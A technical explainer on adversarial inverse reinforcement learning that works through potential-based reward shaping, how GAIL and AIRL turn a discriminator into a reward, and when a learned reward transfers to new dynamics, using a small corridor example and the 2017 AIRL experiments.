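# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: recovering the expert's reward or learning a shaping reward for a given goal

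## The two objectives and the terms they rest on

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a way to learn a reward function from examples. An expert, human or machine, demonstrates a task. A learning agent tries the same task, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The discriminator's output serves as the agent's reward, which is higher when the agent behaves more like the expert. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gave the method its name and its acronym, AIRL.

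Researchers want two different things from such a reward. For example, suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. It has fifty recordings of a human operator doing this, and perhaps also a sensor that reads 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Someone might use the recordings to work out what the operator cared about, including things the sensor does not register, such as keeping the cup upright. The resulting reward should still make sense for a different arm in a different kitchen. Someone else might let the sensor alone define success and use the recordings only to help the arm learn. Random movement will almost never put a cup on a shelf, so the arm needs some signal along the way, and any signal will do if it reduces the number of training attempts without changing what counts as success.

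The two aims lead to different results when the operator's habits conflict with the sensor's readings. If the arm swings wide to the left in every recording, the operator may have been avoiding a lamp or may have a stiff shoulder. Recovering the operator's reward requires determining which explanation is right. If the goal is only to get the cup onto the shelf, the arm can take a shorter path as soon as the sensor confirms that this works.

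### Basic terms, and a corridor to try them on

A reinforcement learning task consists of states, the actions available to the agent, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward for every step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with the reward t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

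The extrinsic reward is the task's own reward, such as the cup sensor's reading. It is often sparse, meaning zero on almost every step, whereas a dense reward carries some information on every step.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent moves one cell left or right on each step, except in cell 0, where it can only move right. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 reaches cell 4 on its fourth step, so its reward is discounted three times and its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A state's optimal value is the best return achievable from that state. The optimal values for cells 0 to 3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

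Demonstrations record the states an expert passed through and the actions it took, without any rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the expert's reward function from them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the first IRL algorithms in 2000, wanted to recover the reward rather than simply copy the policy because they saw the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*). However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that some candidate rewards differ in ways that never affect the optimal policy, while others lead to different behaviour, but possibly only in states the expert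 never visited.

Real experts also make mistakes, but a strictly optimal agent would never take even one step back in the corridor. Most work on adversarial IRL therefore assumes a maximum-entropy expert, which maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Such an expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's long-run value, including future bonuses. If one action's Q is 1 lower than another's in the same state, the expert picks it about 2.7 times less often. Every demonstration has a probability above zero. Economists derived the same formula by assuming that people always take the best option but have random, unobserved tastes at each moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two accounts.

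The last basic term is the occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For the agent that walks straight down the corridor, it is 1 for "right in cell 0", then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the same action in cells 1, 2 and 3. The expected return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that step, here 0.729 × 1. An agent that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure therefore has the same expected return as the expert under any reward on states and actions, even one that nobody has written down. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also rely on the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

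### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding an extra reward F to the extrinsic reward R, training the agent on the sum, and judging it by R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term only for such additions and calls it replacement when a learned reward takes the place of R. The guarantee below applies only to additions.

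Careless additions to a reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a well-known example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. They reported that the bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

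The same problem can occur in the corridor. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. It collects 2.45 by walking from cell 0 to the goal, but 3.08 by walking to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the additions that avoid this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and pay for a step from state s to state s′ the amount

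F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged takes a few lines. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states of one episode of n steps. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Multiply out the brackets. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. The sum telescopes to

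γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for everybody. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), has to go. If the task never ends, it shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task has an end, setting Φ to zero in every terminal state removes it. What is left is

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The argument applies to each trajectory separately and doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it also holds in stochastic environments.

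It is easy to forget that a terminal state's potential must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as handing out potential on one step and taking it back on the next. A terminal state has no next step, so any potential it has stays in the return. Suppose every cell of the corridor, including cell 4, has a potential of −2. Each step then pays an extra 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. An agent that shuttles forever collects 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than the 1.42 it would collect by walking from cell 0 to the goal. Setting the potential of cell 4 to zero fixes this.

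Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look optimal. The converse covers only additions, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves which policies are optimal. Ng's result assumes a fixed Φ, so a potential that changes during training needs its own argument.

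Preserving the optimal policy does not by itself make learning faster. A potential can leave that policy unchanged and still be useless, or mislead the learner for a long time. In principle, the most helpful potential is the optimal value function, because the reward for each step then reflects that step's later consequences. In the corridor, this means potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3, and 0 for cell 4.

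| Cell | Potential | Extrinsic reward, step right | Shaped reward, step right | Shaped reward, step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | no such move |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

The shaped columns include the extrinsic reward. A step left from cell 2 earns a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the final step into the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. Under the extrinsic reward, an agent that looks only one step ahead cannot tell which way to move until it reaches cell 3. Under the shaped reward, the same agent goes straight to the goal, because every step back has an immediate negative reward. The value −0.171 is the advantage of stepping left in cell 2, which is the discounted return from that move minus the return from the best one.

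We can check the theorem against the table. Walking from cell 0 to the goal gives a return of 0.729 under the extrinsic reward and 0 under the shaped one. Moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever gives 0 and −0.729. Shaping lowers both returns by 0.729, the potential of cell 0, so the difference between them stays the same.

Anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate, and demonstrations are one source for it.

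The same theorem is a problem for anyone trying to recover the expert's reward. An expert in the corridor walks right whether it follows the extrinsic reward or the shaped reward in the table. Fu and colleagues stress that one cannot in general tell such rewards apart from an optimal agent's demonstrations, unless one restricts the kind of reward the method may learn. Kang shows that a maximum-entropy expert does not remove this ambiguity, because a potential shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the expert's choice depends only on the differences between them.

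### What "unbiased" can mean

A learned reward can be unbiased in at least three senses, and people do not always say which one they mean.

One objective is to recover a reward free of shaping, which contains what the expert valued with no difference of potentials added. Fu and colleagues aim for this. They call a reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under each of the dynamics in the set.

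The table's shaped reward fails this test. Suppose an agent has stored it by cell and button, so that "right" always gives a reward of 0 and "left" always gives a negative one. If the buttons are then swapped in cells 1 to 3, "right" moves the agent left there but still gives 0. The best policy under the stored reward therefore ends up moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever. A reward of 1 for entering cell 4 still works after the swap.

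*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses "unbiased" in a different sense, to mean free of termination bias. If the reward is positive on every step, an agent can collect more of it by prolonging the episode, whatever the expert did. If the reward is negative on every step, the agent may do best to end the episode as soon as it can, even where the expert was trying to keep going. The corridor with 0.2 added to each step is a small example of this bias.

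Under the conditions of their theorem, Fu and colleagues recover the true reward up to a constant. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can determine whether the agent ever finishes a task that can end.

In the remaining sense, which concerns behaviour, training on the reward should produce a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, aims at this, and they regard recovering a reward as an indirect approach that takes a lot of computation for anyone who only wants to imitate. A method can succeed in this sense without recovering a reward. Fu and colleagues observe that once GAIL's policy matches the expert, its ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. This constant output gives no information about what the expert wanted.

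Conversely, a reward can describe the expert's aim correctly while its optimal policy differs from the expert's behaviour. An expert in the corridor might want only to reach cell 4 but absent-mindedly step back from cell 2 on one trip in ten. A policy that matches this expert's occupancy measure will also step back occasionally. The reward of 1 at cell 4 describes the expert's aim exactly, and its optimal policy never steps back. Which policy is faithful to the expert depends on whether one wants to copy the expert's behaviour or purpose.

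Someone who has the cup sensor and wants a working arm soon needs less than any of this. The learned signal can contain a lot of shaping, and the final policy can differ completely from the operator's, as long as the policy that is best by the sensor stays best and the arm finds it sooner. Of the three faults, only termination bias must be fixed, because an arm that gains reward by hovering near the shelf never puts the cup down.

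## How a discriminator is turned into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning takes its training scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. In adversarial imitation learning, the policy is the generator, and its samples are the steps the agent takes in its environment.

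### The training loop

GAIL and AIRL both repeat four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these from the expert's states and actions.
3. Give every recorded step a reward, calculated from the discriminator's output.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

Each round reuses the same demonstrations but needs new data from the policy, because the reward compares the expert with the current policy. Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the discriminator per round and then one policy step with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much the action probabilities can change at once. Fu and colleagues fit AIRL's discriminator by logistic regression and allow any reinforcement learning algorithm in step 4. Unlike older IRL algorithms, this loop doesn't have to solve a complete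 reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, but it still needs a lot of interaction with the environment. In Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments on simulated control tasks, it needed few demonstrations but about as much interaction as training the experts on the true reward had taken.

What does a perfectly trained discriminator output? Suppose that some step, say "right in cell 2", has frequency p in the expert's data and q in the policy's, and that the discriminator sees equal amounts of both. Its training objective for this step is

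p log D + q log(1 − D).

The derivative is zero where p/D = q/(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + q). It follows that D/(1 − D) = p/q, and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q).

The classifier estimates how many times more often the expert takes a step than the policy does. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, note that this estimate depends on using equal amounts of expert and policy data. Using twice as much expert data as policy data adds log 2 to the logarithm of the estimate for every step.

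AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which is log(p/q). GAIL uses −log(1 − D), which is log(1 + p/q). Both are high where the expert takes a step more often than the policy. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives both from one formula by changing how it measures the distance between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures. GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats expert and policy symmetrically. AIRL uses the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the policy's steps, which becomes very large if the policy often does things that the expert almost never does.

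### From whole trajectories to single steps

GAIL came first, in June 2016. Ho and Ermon started from the older problem of finding a reward under which the expert does better than every other policy. They proved that if any reward function is allowed, an agent trained on the recovered reward reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. An exact match is useless in a large environment, because most states and actions never occur in a finite set of recordings, and the agent could never visit them. They therefore added a penalty on the choice of reward, and chose a penalty that turns the problem into training a classifier on single steps.

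AIRL's discriminator descends from a paper that appeared five months later. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, started from the fact that a policy's action probabilities are available. Nobody can easily calculate how likely an image generator is to produce a given picture, so an ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio p/q from samples alone. With a policy one can look up q, which leaves only p to learn. For p they used the maximum-entropy model, in which the expert follows a trajectory τ with probability exp(R(τ))/Z. Here R(τ) is the learned reward summed over the whole trajectory, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discriminator becomes

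D(τ) = [exp(R(τ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

This discriminator is optimal when exp(R(τ))/Z equals p(τ), regardless of the policy. Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence could make training more stable.

Finn and colleagues also proved that training such a discriminator is a form of maximum-entropy IRL. The hard part of maximum-entropy IRL is computing Z, a sum over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning, an earlier algorithm, estimates Z from sampled trajectories and reweights them to correct for how likely the sampling policy was to produce each one. Finn and colleagues showed that training the discriminator gives the same estimate of Z and the same gradient for R, and that the policy's objective becomes the learned reward plus an entropy bonus.

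The trajectory formula is sound only where actions have deterministic outcomes. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Multiplying the formula by the probability of each outcome penalizes a lucky trip through the shortcut by only log 2, about 0.69. With a low enough discount factor, the model then predicts that the expert takes the shortcut, although the sure path has the higher expected return.

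Finn and colleagues did not test their method. When Fu and colleagues implemented it in 2017, they found that a discriminator over whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. This is plausible because fifty recordings of fifty steps each contain only 50 trajectories but 2,500 single steps, and a single score for a whole episode doesn't show which steps were wrong. AIRL still fills in the policy's probabilities, but its discriminator classifies single steps, as GAIL's does.

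### Deriving AIRL's reward

AIRL's discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s and f is a function, usually a neural network, that training adjusts. The policy's probability enters as "pre-computed" input, as Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it. Discriminator training changes f and nothing else.

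The numerator and denominator give

1 − D = π(a|s) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)].

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the common denominator:

D / (1 − D) = exp(f(s, a)) / π(a|s).

Taking logarithms gives AIRL's reward:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The term −log π(a|s) is large for actions that the policy rarely takes, and its average over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy. An agent trained on AIRL's reward therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomising. The maximum-entropy expert solves the same kind of problem, with its own reward in place of f. GAIL has no built-in entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon add one with an adjustable weight, which they set to zero in all but one of their tasks.

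Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's reward is also the sum of two standard GAN objectives, −log(1 − D) and log D. Finn and colleagues used the same sum because the discriminator easily recognises the policy's data early in training. D is then close to 0, where −log(1 − D) hardly changes from one step to the next but log D is steep, so the agent still gets more reward for steps that look slightly more like the expert's.

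### One state worked through

In a simple example, the expert and the learner visit a single state equally often. The expert goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, while the learner starts out with 0.5 for each. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.9/1.4 = 0.643 for right and 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 for left. AIRL's rewards are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for right and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for left. GAIL's rewards are log(1 + 0.9/0.5) = 1.030 for right and log(1 + 0.1/0.5) = 0.182 for left. The table repeats the calculation for learners that go right more often.

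| Learner's probability of right | AIRL, right | AIRL, left | GAIL, right | GAIL, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 1.030 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 | 0.118 | −0.693 | 0.754 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | −0.054 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 1.099 |

In the last row the learner goes right more often than the expert, and both methods now give the higher reward to left.

The function f doesn't appear in the table because it is the same in every row. Adding log π back to AIRL's reward in the first row gives 0.588 − 0.693 = −0.105 for right and −1.609 − 0.693 = −2.303 for left. These are log 0.9 and log 0.1, the logarithms of the expert's probabilities. The other rows give the same two numbers.

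This affects step 4 of the loop. Suppose the learner, which goes right with probability 0.5, fully optimises GAIL's rewards of 1.030 and 0.182 as fixed values, with no entropy bonus. It will then go right every time and overshoot the expert. With AIRL, if only f stays fixed and the learner recalculates −log π as its policy changes, the best policy has probabilities exp(−0.105) = 0.9 and exp(−2.303) = 0.1, so the learner matches the expert after one update. More generally, Arenz and Neumann prove that AIRL converges as long as each update improves the policy on the current reward, assuming an optimal discriminator, whereas guarantees for ordinary adversarial methods require small policy updates.

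The same feature has led to a dispute about what AIRL minimises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) inserts the ideal discriminator into AIRL's policy objective and obtains the reverse KL divergence. *f-IRL* (2020) objects that this argument assumes an ordinary discriminator, while AIRL's contains the policy. Right after a perfect fit, both kinds of discriminator give the same rewards and move the policy in the same direction if the update is very small. They give different results when the policy moves further before the next fit.

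The example depends on the expert and the learner visiting the state equally often. If the expert visits it three times as often, the ratio p/q triples for both actions, and an ideal f rises by log 3 to 0.993 and −1.204. Until the learner's visits match the expert's, f therefore combines the expert's action probabilities with a bonus for states the learner visits too rarely. The bonus helps the learner find those states, but it isn't a difference of potentials, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Arenz and Neumann make the related criticism that the gradient in Fu and colleagues' derivation agrees with that of maximum-entropy IRL only after convergence, and only if the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly.

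The original papers use different labels and signs, which affects any comparison with these numbers. Ho and Ermon label the policy's data 1 and use log D as a cost, which in the convention used here is the reward −log(1 − D). *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates their objective with the expert labeled 1. Using Ho and Ermon's original cost, log D, with that label gives rewards of 0.442 for right and 1.792 for left, so the agent learns to avoid what the expert does. Fu and colleagues label the expert 1, but the trajectory reward in their background section has the opposite sign to the one in their algorithm. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also label the expert 1 and write GAIL's reward as log D. This ranks the two actions correctly, but it is always negative, while −log(1 − D) is always positive, and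 the difference matters when episodes can end.

### What is left at convergence

Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, so GAIL's reward is log 2 = 0.693 for every action in every state and AIRL's policy reward is 0. In AIRL, however, D = 1/2 also means that exp(f) equals π, and π is now the expert's policy π_E. Hence

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

AIRL's formula keeps f separate from the policy it is compared with, so f retains the learned information. GAIL's discriminator combines the two in a single output, where they cancel once the policy matches the expert.

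The logarithm of a probability may not look like a reward. For a maximum-entropy expert, however, it has a direct meaning. Such an expert picks actions in proportion to exp(Q), so that

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s)) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions in the state. V is the state's value with the entropy bonus included. Taking logarithms gives f = Q − V, the advantage in the entropy-regularised problem. If Q is 2 for right and −0.197 for left, V is 2.105, and the advantages are the −0.105 and −2.303 of the worked example. Even the better action has a slightly negative advantage, because V includes the bonus for randomising and is therefore a little higher than the best Q.

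Now write Q in terms of the expert's reward r. If action a leads from s to s′ with certainty, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), and

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is the expert's reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the optimal value function. If the outcome of an action is random, V(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states. The shaping results from fitting the discriminator perfectly with no restriction on f, rather than from an explicit step in the algorithm.

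In the training environment, such a reward is as easy to learn from as the corridor's shaped reward, even with the entropy bonus, because f already includes the future consequences of each action and the agent never has to plan ahead. Suppose that all future values under f are zero. The value of each state is then the logarithm of the sum of exp(f) over its actions. The terms of that sum are the expert's action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the value of each state is also zero. This is consistent with the assumption, and with a discount factor below 1 it is the only consistent solution.

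A designer of shaping rewards would want these properties, and they come from trying to fit the expert faithfully. But f can take any value in states that neither the expert nor the policy visits, because there is no data there for the discriminator to compare. The value function inside f also reflects the expert's reward, which may differ from the task's. If the robot arm's operator swung wide only because of a stiff shoulder, f still ranks the wide swing above the direct path. And since f is the logarithm of the operator's action probabilities, it contains no more information about the operator's aims than those probabilities do. Deriving a reward from f that still makes sense in another kitchen requires an additional assumption about what the reward can depend on.

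## Separating the expert's reward from shaping

An unrestricted f learns the expert's reward plus shaping, combined into one number for each state and action. If someone swaps the corridor's buttons, f still gives a higher reward for "right", which now leads away from the goal. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still work after this kind of change, so they assumed that the expert's reward depends only on the state. A function of the state alone cannot encode "press right in cell 2" because it gives every action in a cell the same value.

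By itself this restriction would cripple the discriminator. Its ideal f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and a function of the state gives every action the same number. Fu and colleagues therefore added a second learned function, h, to take up the shaping:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Training adjusts g and h together, using the same classification objective as before. The action matters only through the next state s′ it leads to. After training, g serves as the learned reward. The claim is that g equals the true reward r and h equals the expert's value function V, each plus a constant.

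### Why g should come out right

If every action has a certain outcome, the ideal f is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), as the previous section derived. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore satisfies

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Write k = h − V for the error in h. Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = k(s) − γk(s′).

The left side is the same whatever the agent does in s, so the right side must be too. Therefore k must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. For example, the agent can reach cells 1 and 3 from cell 2, so k(1) = k(3). Every state with more than one possible next state gives equalities like this. If these equalities link all the states, k equals a constant c everywhere. Then h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, as claimed.

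The argument uses four conditions:

- The expert's true reward depends only on the current state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and links carry over, so that if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Fu and colleagues call this decomposability.
- The discriminator has reached its ideal f on every possible step.

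Under the condition on the reward, g can represent whether the cup is upright, which is a fact about the state, but not whether the arm used as little force as possible, which is a fact about its actions. Even the corridor's reward fails the condition as it stands, because a reward for entering cell 4 depends on where a step ends. An easy fix is to have the agent take one last step in cell 4 and collect the 1 there, after which the episode ends. The reward then depends only on the current cell, and the only effect is a delay of one step, which lowers cell 0's return from 0.729 to 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

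### Even and odd cells

The corridor also violates the condition on links, and the repair is less obvious. The agent moves exactly one cell on every step, so it alternates between even and odd cells. Cell 1 links cells 0 and 2, cell 2 links cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 links cells 2 and 4, but no cell links an even cell to an odd one.

Now add 0.9 to the reward in cells 0 and 2, and −1 to the reward in cells 1 and 3. An agent walking from cell 0 to the goal collects

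0.9 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.9 − 0.729 × 1 + 0.656 = 0.656,

exactly as before. Every bonus in an even cell cancels against the discounted penalty one step later. An agent that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 forever also gets what it got before, namely 0. The additions are potential-based shaping with a potential of 1 in the odd cells and 0 elsewhere, and it happens to come out as a function of the current cell. The expert behaves identically under both rewards, and AIRL's f is identical too if h is lowered by 1 in the odd cells. No quantity of demonstrations favours one g over the other.

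Suppose the agent then gains a "stay" action. Staying put earns nothing under the true reward, so the agent should still walk to cell 4. Under the altered reward, however, waiting in cell 0 earns 0.9 on every step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the agent never leaves.

The problem would not have arisen if the stay button had been there when the expert gave its demonstrations. A stay button in cell 0 alone would link cells 0 and 1, which would join the two groups. Fu and colleagues point out that such self-transitions satisfy their condition, and say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. But anyone who wants to reuse a reward has to check that the environment where the demonstrations took place satisfies the condition.

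### Does a transferable reward have to ignore the next state?

Fu and colleagues also state a converse (Theorem 5.2), that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Taken literally, this is false. Shaping with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. Adding this term to the true reward therefore gives a reward that is disentangled under all dynamics but depends on s′.

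When the corridor's buttons are swapped, pressing "right" in cell 2 becomes a step back, so a reward calculated from the cells gives it a score of −0.171, the original table's value for a step back. "Right" keeps its old score only if the reward is stored by cell and button.

The theorem's proof consists of one example, in which the reward is defined on states and actions. From a start state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning from A to S earns a reward of 1 and returning from B earns −1, with no discounting. An equivalent reward gives 1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b, and nothing for the return. If the effects of a and b are swapped, an agent with this second reward keeps taking a, lands in B every time and loses 1 on each round trip. The example is correct, but the agent fails because its reward depends on the action taken. If the reward instead gave 1 for arriving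 in A and −1 for arriving in B, the agent would switch to b and avoid the loss. The example therefore shows that shaping defined on actions can fail when the dynamics change, but not that a transferable reward must ignore the state in which a step ends.

After AIRL has been trained with a state-only g, a new agent can be trained on either g alone or the full g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), evaluated on the new agent's own steps. In theory, both rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, apart from differences in how episode endings are treated. Including the old h may speed up learning in the new environment, or slow it down if the route to the goal has changed a lot.

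Taking s′ as an input would not be safe without the split between reward and shaping. A plain network that maps s, a and s′ to a number has no training data for "press right in cell 2 and land in cell 1", which was impossible before the swap, so its output for that step is arbitrary. AIRL computes the shaping for that step from h(1) and h(2), which it has learned from other steps.

### The experiments of 2017

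Fu and colleagues tested the state-only form in three settings where the dynamics change. In each, they learned a reward in one environment and then used it to train a new policy in another.

The smallest experiment used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 for any action in state 0 and no reward elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but it recovered the advantage when g could also depend on the action. After the transition probabilities were redrawn, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent one did only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

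In the second setting, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. The route round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations, but the test blocked it and opened one on the right. The third setting used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows mean scores over five runs, including their comparison with Finn's discriminator over whole trajectories.

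| What was carried over to the test | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, g of the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, g of state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward is practically as good as the true one. The result for the ant is weaker. Trained on the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and then crawling on its hind legs, while every alternative failed to move forward. But it reached only about 41% of the score that the same training algorithm reached on the true reward. If g had been the true reward plus a constant, the two scores should have been about equal. Either g was wrong somewhere or it was harder to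 train on, and the scores don't show which. Fu and colleagues say that the true reward is hard to extract exactly in this task.

Some features of the design favoured AIRL. "Reach this place" and "run forwards" are goals about states, so the main assumption was close to true. In the continuous tasks, g was a linear function of the state and only h was a neural network, so g could absorb little shaping. The GAIL row shows only that a policy trained with four legs doesn't work with two, which was to be expected, and doesn't test GAIL's reward. Comparing the first two rows does isolate the idea, because only the inputs of g differ, and the gap is large in both tasks.

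A further experiment measured plain imitation, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change of environment.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, g of state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, g of the state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |

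GAIL and the action-dependent AIRL perform similarly, and each is ahead on two of the four tasks. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief that learning a reward makes imitation less efficient. The state-only version, however, is the worst of the three on three tasks, and on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it gets less than half the score of the action-dependent version. They don't explain why. The usual reward for Half-Cheetah includes a penalty for large actions, which a function of the state cannot express, but this may not fully explain the gap, because the usual reward for Ant includes one too and the loss there is much smaller.

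The version of AIRL that imitated the expert best was not the one that transferred to new dynamics. Restricting the reward to depend only on state makes imitation worse, with no benefit to someone who only wants the expert's behaviour in the expert's own environment. Someone who expects the dynamics to change needs the restriction, but has to accept the risk that the expert's reward also depends on actions.

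### What an expert's choices can reveal

The ambiguity AIRL tries to remove is not a defect of adversarial training. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what somebody could infer who knew a maximum-entropy expert's policy and the dynamics perfectly. Their answer is that one can pick any function v of the state whatsoever and find exactly one reward under which v is the value function and the expert's policy is optimal. For an expert with the entropy bonus used so far, this reward is

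r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

where E stands for the average over the possible next states.

Counting parameters gives the same result. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 rewards, one for each state-action pair. The policy has only 48 independent probabilities, because the four in each state add up to 1. This leaves 16 free parameters in the reward, corresponding to one potential per state.

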